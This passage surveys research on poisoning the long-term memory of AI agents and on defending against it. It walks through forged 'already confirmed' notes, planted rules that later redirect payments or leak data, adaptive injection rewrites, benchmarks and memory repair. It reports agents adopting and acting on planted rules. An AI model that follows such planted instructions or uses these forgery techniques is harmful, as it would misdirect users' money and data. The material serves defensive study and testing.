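The pre-filled "Summarize with AI" prompts that Microsoft found are a harder case, because some ask the assistant to trust a company. SAFE-Mem classes a decision about whom to trust as a permission, its highest kind, so the cap would not protect against such a prompt if the software recorded it as the user's own words.

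### Checking claims about what the agent has done

Some stored claims are about the agent's own past. An attacker might forge a note that the finance agent has already confirmed the new account with the user. If the agent believes the note, it skips the confirmation. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* introduced this attack, called FARMA, along with a defence, SENTINEL, that looks for suspicious wording.

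Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, check such claims against a record of what the agent actually did. Their system, PoEM, keeps a ledger that only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to. When a safety step runs, that code adds an entry with the action a, its subject x, the step number s and an authentication code m:

mᵢ = HMAC(key; aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard message authentication code, like the tags in the witnessed-request gate. Each code depends on the one before it, so an attacker without the key can't insert or alter an entry unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, PoEM does the following:

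1. It verifies the chain of codes.
2. It looks for an entry with the same step and the same subject.
3. It allows the skip if both checks succeed. Otherwise, the agent has to perform the step.

Rahman and Kim tested the system on medical records, question answering and purchases, with three models. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Defence | Success of obvious forgeries | Success of reworded forgeries | Legitimate skips allowed |
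|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, as reproduced by Rahman and Kim | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Detecting unusual entries | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signatures failed because the attacker in this test controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the forgeries carried valid signatures. PoEM blocked all 300 reworded attacks on each model. That follows largely from its rule, since a step that never ran has no ledger entry. It also blocked no skip backed by a real entry, which is the more informative result. PoEM withstood three attacks designed against it: a forged ledger entry, a real entry for a different subject, and a note claiming that the source was exempt from checking. A simpler version that ignored the subject and the chain failed against the first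 two.

PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and it fails if an attacker obtains the key or can trigger the real action. Entries also never expire, so a check from last year would still justify skipping one today. For the rent, the subject of the entry would have to be the account number, because if it were the landlord, last year's confirmation of the old account would let the agent skip confirming the new one. The entries Rahman and Kim describe also have no field for the outcome, so a check that failed would look the same as one that passed. A finance agent would need to record both that it asked the user and what the user answered.

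## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

Any check that stops a forged notice can also stop something the user wanted. These losses take several forms, and a single usefulness score can hide most of them.

| Cost | What the user notices | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten requests | The agent has lost something the user asked it to keep | Share of requests to remember that the agent later answers correctly |
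| Blocked actions | The agent refuses a genuine payment | Share of legitimate tasks or actions completed |
| Extra confirmations | The agent keeps asking for approval | Share of legitimate actions that need approval |
| Lost sharing | A flatmate's useful note is no longer available | Share of memories removed from harmless questions |
| Computing time | Slower answers or a larger bill | Time per check, or number of model calls |

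### Computing time

Computing time is the smallest of these drawbacks when ordinary code makes the decision. Louck's action gate takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, which is 1.5 million times as fast as a model judge.

SAFE-Mem needs extra model calls because a model assigns some of its labels. Li and colleagues counted the calls in one full run of the MPBench attack benchmark. An undefended memory needed 33,955 calls. SAFE-Mem needed 18% to 20% more, mostly to classify each request before searching memory. A-MemGuard needed 88% more than the undefended memory. These counts don't account for the length of each call, so the effect on the bill could be larger or smaller.

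### Forgotten requests

Li and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of what the defences do to memory. They wrote every MPBench case, harmful and harmless, into one user's memory and then asked the later questions. They used four measures:

- Attack success is the share of 2,999 attack cases in which the answer endorses or acts on the planted memory. An answer that only reports what a document said doesn't count.
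- Recall is the share of 249 explicit requests to remember something that the agent later answers with the right content.
- Restraint is the share of 2,607 harmless cases in which a document merely suggests something about the user and the agent doesn't assert it as fact.
- LoCoMo accuracy is the share of correct answers to 1,540 questions about ten long conversations that contain no attack.

The table gives the lowest and highest result across GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

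| Defence | Attack success | Recall | Restraint | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% | 35.1–45.8% | 39.5–50.4% |
| A-MemGuard | 7.1–41.0% | 56.2–73.5% | 37.3–64.0% | 19.7–38.9% |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4% | 67.9–81.1% | 35.3–56.5% | 39.5–50.1% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% | 94.7–98.7% | 39.5–50.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% | 48.4–51.4% | 47.0–61.3% |

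TMA-NM stopped nearly every attack, but the agent also forgot at least nine in ten of the things the user had asked it to remember. In this test, TMA-NM withheld every entry derived from outside content. Suppose the tenant types "remember that I pay bills early, and summarise this email". If the software writes its notes with both the request and the email in view, the note about paying early gets the email's level, and TMA-NM withholds it. Most of MPBench's requests to remember something arrive alongside outside content. SAFE-Mem extracts a preference like this from the user's own sentences, so it keeps the user's authority.

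The same forgetting explains TMA-NM's high restraint, since an agent that recalls almost nothing has few claims about the user to repeat. SAFE-Mem still asserted a claim that had only been suggested in about half of those cases. That is better than no defence, but worse than A-MemGuard on Haiku and Qwen.

On LoCoMo, TMA-NM hardly reduced accuracy because the conversations contain no outside documents for it to withhold. SAFE-Mem improved accuracy because it also retrieves passages in the speakers' own words, which the other defences in the test don't do. Its permission levels lowered accuracy by a little under four percentage points. With the same retrieval and nothing withheld, accuracy was 64.9% on GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 61.3% and 54.6% for the full system. The loss doesn't show up in a comparison with the undefended memory because the better retrieval more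 than makes up for it.

On a second memory test, LongMemEval, SAFE-Mem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2%. But accuracy fell from 39.1% to 33.1% on questions that draw on several sessions, and from 33.3% to 16.7% on questions about the user's preferences. There were only 30 preference questions, so the second drop amounts to five answers. One possible cause is that the model gave some of the user's remarks a level too low for the filter to admit them.

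### Why TMA-NM's own tests found no loss

The 100% legitimate utility that Louck reports for TMA-NM is compatible with recall of 2.0% to 9.6% because the two tests measure different things. Louck's figure is the share of legitimate actions that went ahead when trusted sources had confirmed the value involved. It doesn't measure whether the agent can remember what the user asked it to keep. The same experiment also included legitimate actions that relied on unconfirmed outside information, and TMA-NM sent all of those to the user for approval.

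The rival test also applied TMA-NM more strictly than its design requires. Li and colleagues ran it through Louck's own monitor but withheld whole entries from answers as well as actions, whereas Louck's design lets the agent mention an untrusted item together with its source.

Li and colleagues therefore tested a narrower interpretation, in which TMA-NM guards only security-relevant values such as a payee. Memory then worked almost normally, with recall on Qwen3.8-Flash rising from 2.0% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% with no defence. But attack success on that model rose from 1.4% to 35.3%, and it reached 39.4% on GPT-4o-mini. In this test, neither interpretation of TMA-NM both protected answers and preserved memory.

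MemLineage had a similar disadvantage because it enforces its labels when an agent takes a sensitive action, while MPBench scores answers. With MemLineage, attacks on GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 24.6% of the time, barely below the 26.7% with no defence, but this is weak evidence of how well it would protect a payment.

Each defence wins on its own team's test, because Louck's benchmark favours a scheme that controls actions by origin, while the test by Li and colleagues favours one that admits the same note for some questions and not for others. A developer who needs to protect only payments can largely disregard TMA-NM's poor recall, because the narrower reading avoids it, but one who also needs trustworthy answers can't rely on the 100% figure.

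### Lost sharing between users

In the EHRAgent test on shared medical records, Li and colleagues counted both the attacks that ran and the memories each defence removed from harmless questions:

| Defence | Attacks that ran | Memories lost to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| A-MemGuard | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| MemLineage | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| A separate memory for each user | 0.0% | 71.4% |
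| SAFE-Mem | 0.0% | 2.0% |

TMA-NM lost almost as much usefulness as full isolation did. A household that applied it this way might gain little from having the tenant and the flatmate share an agent. SAFE-Mem lost far less because its scope check still lets the agent report what other users' notes say.

The 2.0% understates how much usefulness the victim of an attack loses with SAFE-Mem. When the call check blocked code for the wrong patient, the victim didn't get the wrong records, but didn't get the right ones either. The count of lost memories also doesn't measure how many harmless answers became worse, since some of the removed memories may not have mattered.

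### Blocked actions

Several defences described earlier block legitimate work, including TMA-NM without elevation, lineage tracking that refuses by default, a Progent policy fixed at the first request, and the source filter that Cerruti and colleagues tested.

An average usefulness score can hide the fact that an agent can no longer do one kind of task at all. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) divides an email assistant's tasks into seven kinds, according to whether they need memory, the inbox or the ability to send. In the attack studied, one email leaves an instruction with the agent that has no effect until the user mentions something sensitive, such as their income, which the agent then sends to the attacker.

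They reported two averages. The ordinary mean treats a lost task type as a dent in the total. The harmonic mean of n success rates is

n / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ)

and it falls to zero if any one rate is zero. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations, and the attack figures are for an attack triggered after 100 harmless sessions.

| Defence | Mean success | Harmonic mean | Attack success |
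|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Store only the user's messages | 89% | 70% | 5% |
| Store nothing after reading untrusted content | 71% | 0% | 5% |
| Cut each stored item to 80 characters | 89% | 88% | 30% |
| Block sending in any session that contains untrusted content | 71% | 0% | 0% |

A mean success rate of 71% can hide complete failure at some kinds of task, since an assistant that did five kinds perfectly and always failed at two would score the same. Blocking sending stops the assistant from reading an email and then replying to it, which is much of what an email assistant is for. Storing only the user's messages affects fewer tasks, but it leaves the agent with no record of its own earlier suggestions, and success on tasks that depend on them fell from 95% to 25%. Removing the memory altogether was far worse than any of these restrictions, with a mean of 18%.

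Das and colleagues were not promoting a scheme of their own, and their four defences are simple applications of standard security rules. Their results therefore help show how much usefulness an agent loses with coarse labels, but they are weaker evidence about finer schemes such as SAFE-Mem.

### How one page can taint every later note

Blocking sending in any session with untrusted content is an example of a label on a whole session. Once the agent reads something untrusted, the session becomes untrusted, and so does every note the agent writes afterwards. Suppose the finance agent has this session in April:

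| Event | Label on the note, by session | Label on the note, by source |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks it to remember that they pay bills early | Trusted | Trusted |
| It reads a web page about energy tariffs and saves a summary | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The user asks it to remember that the flatmate now pays for the internet | Untrusted | Trusted |
| It saves the date of the last rent payment from the bank's record | Untrusted | Trusted |

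The last two notes carry the web page's label even though the page had nothing to do with them. The label can then spread to later sessions. If, in May, the agent retrieves the note about the flatmate, that session becomes untrusted before the agent has read anything from outside, and so does whatever it saves next.

The memory in Das and colleagues' results table retrieves eight items at each turn. As a rough estimate, if a tenth of all items are untrusted and the eight are drawn at random, the chance of retrieving at least one untrusted item is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. More than half of sessions would then be untrusted after one turn, and notes from those sessions would raise the share of untrusted items further. Real searches aren't random, so fewer sessions would become untrusted if the untrusted notes covered one narrow subject.

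Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this process label creep and ask how far better system design can limit it. They simulated teams of agents working through tasks of interdependent tool calls, with no language model involved. Some calls introduce a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that receives labelled material keeps the label. Their labels concern secrecy, but distrust accumulates by the same rule. They measured the loss as:

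loss = tool calls that introduce or run under the high label / all tool calls

This measure counts the calls that a policy might block, rather than those it did block. How the agents were connected made a modest difference. With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, routing everything through a central agent added about five percentage points to the loss, compared with letting agents contact each other directly. Connecting them in a ring added about three. The central agent handles every agent's material, so it soon picks up the label and passes it on.

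Using more agents reduced the loss, because each agent's context keeps some material separate. It also created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement. A household could do this by having one worker do all the web browsing. But some loss remained even in the ideal arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to change labels.

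### Labelling each item separately

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) proposes to avoid the problem by labelling each memory item according to the material that supports it. Every item gets two labels, one for trust and one for secrecy. In the paper's example, a session contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session has to take the more restrictive value of each, so everything becomes untrusted and secret, although no item was both.

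AgentKernel instead works through five steps:

1. It divides the session into segments whose sources it knows.
2. It extracts candidate memories.
3. For each candidate, it identifies the segments that support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label that still covers that support, within a set limit on lost usefulness.
5. It keeps several labels if none of them ranks above the others, instead of merging them into the worst case.

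The preference then stays trusted and public. In the April session, the notes about the flatmate and the rent date would also stay trusted.

Labelling each item separately preserves more of the agent's usefulness but adds a risk. An item label can omit an untrusted source if the software misjudges which segments support the item, whereas a session label covers everything the agent read. An attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between a stranger's words and the user's, so that a planted claim seems to rest on the user's request. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on separate limits on what each tool may do to contain the damage.

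AgentKernel's speed, usefulness and resistance to attackers have not yet been measured. The nearest evidence is SAFE-Mem's test, which labelled claims from the user's own sentences and had recall above 83%. Because SAFE-Mem differs from AgentKernel in other ways, this result supports finer labels in general but not AgentKernel's particular method.

### Extra confirmations

Confirmations let the agent do what the labels would otherwise forbid, but they take up the user's attention. Suppose a household pays twelve bills a month, three of them to account numbers found only in emails. Each TMA-NM approval covers a single payment, so the agent would ask for approval 36 times a year unless a trusted source also supplied those numbers. With PerMIT, the design by Jiang and colleagues, the user can approve each account once for the payment tool, so the agent would ask three times in total.

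PerMIT skips the confirmation only when a value matches an approved or user-typed one character for character. This rule makes skipping safe, but it can also cause needless questions. If the user typed an account number with spaces and the agent removed them, the agent would still have to ask the user to confirm it.

Pooling approvals across users could reduce the work further. Jiang and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that as a community grows, the average number of confirmations per user doesn't increase and the risk of wrongly promoting a poisoned item falls. Pooling suits knowledge that many people share, such as a telephone company's repair steps. It would help little with one landlord's account number, because few other users could check it.

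Louck has not yet measured how many questions a real office would face.

### Choosing a setting by the possible harm

No single setting suits all of an agent's work. Das and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of task by how often users need it. In their tests, storing nothing after reading untrusted content was the best defence for users who mostly wanted the agent to remember things, while storing only the user's messages was best for those who mostly wanted help with email.

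Frequency isn't enough for a finance agent, because one rare payment can do more harm than a year of bad summaries. Louck recommends stricter requirements as an action becomes more damaging or harder to reverse. A simple version of this idea is to ask for confirmation when

probability of a forgery × loss if it succeeds > cost of asking

If one emailed account change in a thousand were forged, a rent payment of $1,500 would carry an expected loss of $1.50, which is worth a few seconds of the tenant's time. A $4 parking charge would carry an expected loss of less than half a cent. For the finance agent, the settings might look like this:

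| What the agent is about to do | Possible harm | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the notice said | Low, if it names the source | Allow without asking |
| State which account the landlord uses | The user may pay the wrong account elsewhere | Use only trusted notes, and mention that an unverified notice exists |
| Pay the account the user supplied | Low | Allow without asking |
| Add a reminder based on an email | Small and easy to undo | Allow, but show the source |
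| Pay a new account taken from an email | Large and hard to reverse | Require fresh approval of the exact payee and amount |
| Let future payments skip confirmation | Affects every later payment | Accept only from the user, with fresh approval |

The probability in this rule can change, because an attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it. A forger who can't redirect the rent might send a hundred small invoices instead. The gate should therefore track the total paid to each new account and require confirmation once that total is large enough to matter.

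## Testing the defence and repairing memory after a failure

A developer should test the finance agent's settings before the agent pays any real rent. A forged notice may still get through later, so the developer also needs a way to repair the memory without losing what the user asked the agent to keep.

### A test procedure

1. **State what the attacker controls.** For the finance agent, the attacker might be able to send emails but not type in the user's turn, alter the records of how text arrived, or write to the memory store directly. The statement should also cover how many emails the attacker can send and whether they can take over a trusted tool.
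2. **Run the attacks without the defence.** Otherwise a low attack success rate may only reflect the model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, so every defence looked nearly perfect on that model.
3. **Measure each stage separately.** The attack and the later request should run in separate sessions. Some runs should leave the forged email in the inbox, because an agent that can't recall a note may find the same text through another tool.
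4. **Include benign cases.** Each forged notice needs a genuine counterpart that the user has confirmed. An agent that refuses to pay either account would otherwise get a perfect score.
5. **Let the attacker know the design.** The attacker should be able to read how the defence works, try an attack, see the result and revise it.
6. **Repeat the test enough times,** and report the range of success rates that the results allow.

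For the rent notice, the third step gives five measurements:

| Stage | What to check | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Whether the new account number is in memory, and with what label | Stored as a description |
| Recall | Whether the note enters the context when the user types "pay the rent" | Withheld |
| Answer | Which account the agent names as the landlord's | The one the user gave |
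| Attempted action | Which payee the model puts in the payment call | The one the user gave |
| Completed action | Which account the test bank records as paid | The one the user gave |

A permission scheme can have a high storage rate and still work, provided the labels are right. Attempted and completed actions also need separate counts, because a gate may be blocking many bad payments that the model would otherwise make.

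### How little a zero proves

Suppose none of n attacks succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, and a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, shows by how much. When there are no successes, its upper limit is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

Several zeros reported for the defences described earlier therefore allow quite different success rates:

| Test in which nothing succeeded | Attempts | Upper limit |
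|---|---|---|
| MemLineage with GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 16% |
| The witnessed-request gate, with a summary for the agent to read | 40 | 9% |
| TMA-NM against each kind of laundering | 192 | 2% |
| Planted claims paired with a genuine request in SAFE-Mem | 498 | 0.8% |

A limit of 2% is not very reassuring when sending an email is free. If each forged notice had a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, 50 notices would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. It takes about 380 attempts without a success to bring the limit below 1%, and about 3,840 to bring it below 0.1%.

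The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one notice provide less evidence than twenty different notices, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. The interval applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so a developer who tries 4,000 crude forgeries learns little about whether the defence would stop a careful one.

### Keeping a rule and applying it

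*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents with long-term memory, distinguishes storing a planted rule from the rule's later effect. In one case, which resembles the rent notice, an expense record names one company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to name another in future summaries. The researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine summary.

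The benchmark has 288 cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 settings such as email, finance, health and software maintenance. In 192 cases the planted rule is in outside content, and in the other 96 it is an instruction attributed to a collaborator with few privileges. The attacks have 12 aims, including redirecting a transaction, weakening a security policy and changing a review score. Wang and colleagues group these aims by whether they would harm the user, the owner of a project, or an outsider who never used the agent.

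They ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,456 runs. GPT-5 then judged two things. A rule counted as kept only if memory held all of it, including when it applied and what it changed. It counted as applied only if the agent's final work used the attacker's choice, so quoting or rejecting the rule didn't count. The results for outside content were:

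| Agent and model | Kept the rule | Applied it, if kept | Kept and applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Claude Code with GPT-5 kept the most rules but applied a smaller share of them than OpenClaw did, so a test of storage alone would have ranked it least safe of the four agents. When the rule came as a collaborator's instruction, the agents kept it in 83% to 92% of runs and then applied it in 75% to 90%.

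The attacks were also hard to notice. On average, in 55.7% of the runs where the agent had kept a rule from outside content, it applied the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that the judge considered abnormal. A monitor that checks only for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss these cases.

Smaller experiments tested what makes a rule last. With no sessions in between, Claude Code with GPT-5 applied 70% of the rules it had kept, and this fell to 60% after four unrelated sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure fell from 62.5% to 50%. When a rule's stated scope conflicted with the later record, Claude Code kept the rule 20 percentage points less often, but still applied more than 60% of the rules it kept.

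In another experiment, the planted rule was in an image on a web page, and the model was a newer one, Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent later made the attacker's choice in 40% of runs, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. In six of the runs with the planted rule, the agent made that choice even though the judge had found no saved rule. A tester should therefore run the later task even when the check for a saved rule finds nothing.

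The main results need some caution because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have since been surpassed and the agents had no permission scheme. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, with one follow-up request if it hadn't saved the rule, which probably raised the storage rates. Such requests matter when testing a scheme like SAFE-Mem, where a user's request to keep what a document says can raise the permission level of that content. A developer who reuses these cases should add versions in which the user only asks the agent to read the document.

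Wang and colleagues report intervals of about eight percentage points for the rates at which agents applied rules from outside content. They acknowledge that the intervals treat every run as independent, even though many runs share a case or a template. The true uncertainty is therefore larger.

### From a stored rule to its consequence

MemHarmBench measures only what the agent writes or decides. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the planted rule had an effect outside the agent, such as a message recorded by a simulated email server. Their benchmark has 310 cases in coding and science, daily life and office work. They ran each case once in each of 24 configurations, which combined two agents, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

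The average share of cases that reached each stage was:

| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The planted rule was in memory | 84.2% |
| A later task recalled it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopted it | 53.7% |
| The harmful consequence followed | 50.3% |

Most of the attacks that failed after storage failed because the agent recalled the rule but didn't adopt it. When the agent did adopt the rule, the consequence followed about 94% of the time. An action gate would operate between adoption and consequence, but these configurations had no gate of the kind TMA-NM uses.

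No memory system was consistently safer. Replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack success rate on all three models with OpenClaw, but raised it from 34.8% to 48.7% with Hermes and MiniMax-M3. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of agent, memory and model they plan to use, and retest after changing any of them. A language model judged most stages and agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 decisions, so differences of a few points between configurations mean little.

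### Attackers who adapt

Earlier work on image classifiers and language models showed that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks often fail once the attacker adapts to them.

Li and colleagues rewrote every MPBench attack in four ways, each aimed at one part of SAFE-Mem. In the first, they forged the document's authorship by signing it as the account owner. In the second, they added a forged request for the assistant to remember the planted claim. In the third, they understated the claim, wording it as background information without instructions. In the fourth, they added a statement that the claim agrees with any existing policy, to avoid the check for contradictions.

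| Model and defence | Original attack | Forged author | Forged request | Understated claim | Claimed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 49.8% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Haiku 5.5, no defence | 10.9% | 9.0% | 30.9% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, SAFE-Mem | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, no defence | 41.1% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 42.6% | 48.9% |
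| Qwen3.8-Flash, SAFE-Mem | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The forged request nearly tripled attack success on an undefended Haiku 5.5, which shows that the rewrites could strengthen an attack. With SAFE-Mem, the attack success rate never changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. This fits the design, since SAFE-Mem determines authority from the channel record and the attacker can change only the text.

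This is still a limited test of adaptation, because Li and colleagues used fixed templates, applied them one at a time, and didn't revise them after seeing which attacks failed. The people who built the witnessed-request gate also designed the direct attacks on it. An outside team with time to search might find an attack that both groups missed.

AutoDojo automates such a search. It starts from known injections and ranks them by how many user requests each one hijacks. An attacking model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then analyses why some did better and writes a new one. After six rounds, AutoDojo tests the defence with the best new injection. The attacking model receives only the success or failure of each attempt, without any indication of which defence is in place.

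Ma and colleagues ran this attack on ten defences. Four were detectors or filters that clean up tool output, two changed the prompt, and four were system-level defences that limit what the agent may do. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against the following defences:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
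| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which derives permissions from the user's request. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five main models. ROPE, which allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user, also resisted the attack well. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

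The system-level defences did better because they don't depend on detecting injections. DRIFT was weaker partly because it relies on a language model's judgement, and an attacker can look for wording that this model accepts. The detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced task completion by a quarter to a half even when there was no attack, compared with at most 7 percentage points for Progent and ROPE.

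The amount of detail in the user's request also affected how many attacks got through. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the request specified everything, but 54.2% when the request told the agent to do whatever a document said. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE let through at most 11% for every kind of request. "Pay the rent" falls between a fully specified request and an open-ended one if the user has never given the account number, so a test for the finance agent should include requests with and without the payee.

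These figures come mainly from GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. PIGuard's rate under adaptive attack was 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the size of the gap will differ on current models. AutoDojo also attacks an agent within a single session. Its results support limiting actions over detecting bad text, but they don't show how well a memory label survives in later sessions.

### Failures to test for even when the labels work

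A permission scheme can follow its rules and still lead to a bad payment. The test should include at least the following cases.

Permission labels can't help if an attacker takes over a trusted tool, such as the banking tool. SAFE-Mem assumes that channel records are correct, and the attacker never controlled a trusted channel in its adaptive tests. A developer can test this case by having a test version of each trusted tool return a false account number, then recording which payments go through. If a payment goes through, that tool's output needs to be checked against a second source.

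A page might state a false fact without claiming any authority, for example that a bank is closing its old accounts. If the user asks what the page says, the agent should report it, and the user may then act on it. Li and colleagues place such attacks outside SAFE-Mem's scope and suggest combining it with a defence that judges content. The test can at least check that the agent's answer names the page as its source.

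**An agent can load a memory file as if the user had written it.** In one MemSecBench case, an attacker planted a rule telling a smart-home agent to share device, lock and camera details with an after-sales group without asking again. OpenClaw saved it as the sixth standing rule in its own memory file, then followed it during a routine maintenance request. A labelling scheme wouldn't cover a file like this if it labelled only database entries, or if it lost the label when the software copied the file into the system prompt. The tester should plant a rule in every file the agent loads and check what label reaches the model.

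### Asking the agent to clean its own memory

Suppose the tenant learns in May that the notice was forged. The simplest repair is to tell the agent to remove anything wrong from its memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on copies of the poisoned memories, using one neutral request that didn't identify the planted rule. They counted a repair as successful only if the rule was gone or harmless and every genuine memory the case required was still there.

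On average, the agents dealt with the planted rule in 86.3% of cases, preserved all the required genuine memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Most failed repairs therefore removed the planted rule along with something the user needed. For the finance agent, that could mean deleting the due date along with the forged account.

The agent's software made a large difference to repair. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of the poisoned cases and Hermes only 24.0%. Low attack success didn't guarantee good repair, so a developer has to measure both.

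### Tracing what came from the bad entry

A more reliable repair uses the records that the permission scheme already keeps. By May, the forged notice may have produced a note, a monthly summary and a bill-paying skill, and deleting the note would leave the others in place. The repair can proceed as follows:

1. **Find the original entry.** In the rent case, the user can point to the email. When nobody knows the cause, *MemAudit* (2026) describes a way to rank suspects by estimating how the harmful behaviour would change without each memory and by looking for entries that fit oddly with the rest. Removing the top suspects substantially reduced attack success in its two test settings.
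2. **List its descendants.** The software follows the links from the entry to everything written from it, such as those in the derivation graph of *MemLineage*. Here it is safer to follow even weak links, because a missed descendant keeps the attack alive.
3. **Withdraw them.** The software quarantines the entry and its descendants so that no request can recall them.
4. **Rebuild the genuine parts.** It reruns the steps that wrote the withdrawn notes, this time without the forged notice. The monthly summary then comes back with the real bills.
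5. **Restore an earlier version if rebuilding isn't safe.** The software returns to a copy saved before the notice arrived and replays the later changes without it.

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, built and tested a small system that carries out the last four steps. It starts with the bad entry already identified. The main test used eight scripted task sequences, each with an attack, some genuine information and later questions about both. The results for a memory of separate retrieved entries were:

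| Repair | Attack still worked | Genuine information retained | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the original entry | No | 0% | 8 |
| Erase all memory | No | 0% | 8 |
| Withdraw descendants without rebuilding | No | 0% | 8 |
| Restore an earlier version and replay | No | 75% | 17 |
| Withdraw descendants and rebuild | No | 75% | 9 |

Withdrawing entries was enough to stop the attack, but only rebuilding or replaying kept the genuine information. An agent used eight model calls without any repair. Rebuilding selected notes added one call, and restoring an earlier version added nine. With a rolling summary, the system always had to restore the earlier version because it could never rebuild safely, which is another reason to store claims separately.

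Uyar also tried the repair on a live model, Qwen2.5 14B. The attack worked in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones. With so few runs, the Wilson upper bound on the failure rate after repair is still 39%. The model is also small and old by current standards, and the method depends on complete records of what each note came from.

Repairing memory doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. The developer should use the list of withdrawn notes to find every payment that relied on them, so that the user can contact the bank. The forged email also has to be blocked or marked in the inbox, or the agent may save it again the next time it lists the bills.

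### Poison merged with a genuine memory

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations and a recovery tool that works across several memory systems. The tool removes entries from untrusted sources and quarantines entries from trusted sources if they read like instructions. It can also drop entries with low confidence scores. Removals are reversible by default, and a preview mode lists every change before the tool makes it.

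Munirathinam evaluated recovery with a companion benchmark, PurgeBench, which plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store. The score combines the share of harmful entries removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U), and resistance to the harmful entries returning (R).

score = R × 2EU / (E + U)

Doing nothing makes E zero and erasing everything makes U zero, so both score zero. Of seven recovery procedures, removing entries by untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. It removed the poison in four of the five classes, including laundered and dormant entries. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted facts sounded plausible. Munirathinam designed both the tool and the benchmark, and 30 entries is a small sample, but the gap between the two approaches is large.

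No automatic procedure repaired the fifth class without destroying useful memory. In these cases, the harmful instruction is part of a genuine entry from a trusted source. For example, the finance agent might hold a note, labelled as the user's, that gives the correct rent and due date but the forger's account number. Deleting the note would remove the account number but also the rent and due date. The tool quarantines such entries and leaves the decision to a person.

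The tenant could check the rent note against the lease in a minute, but an office with thousands of merged notes would have a much harder job.

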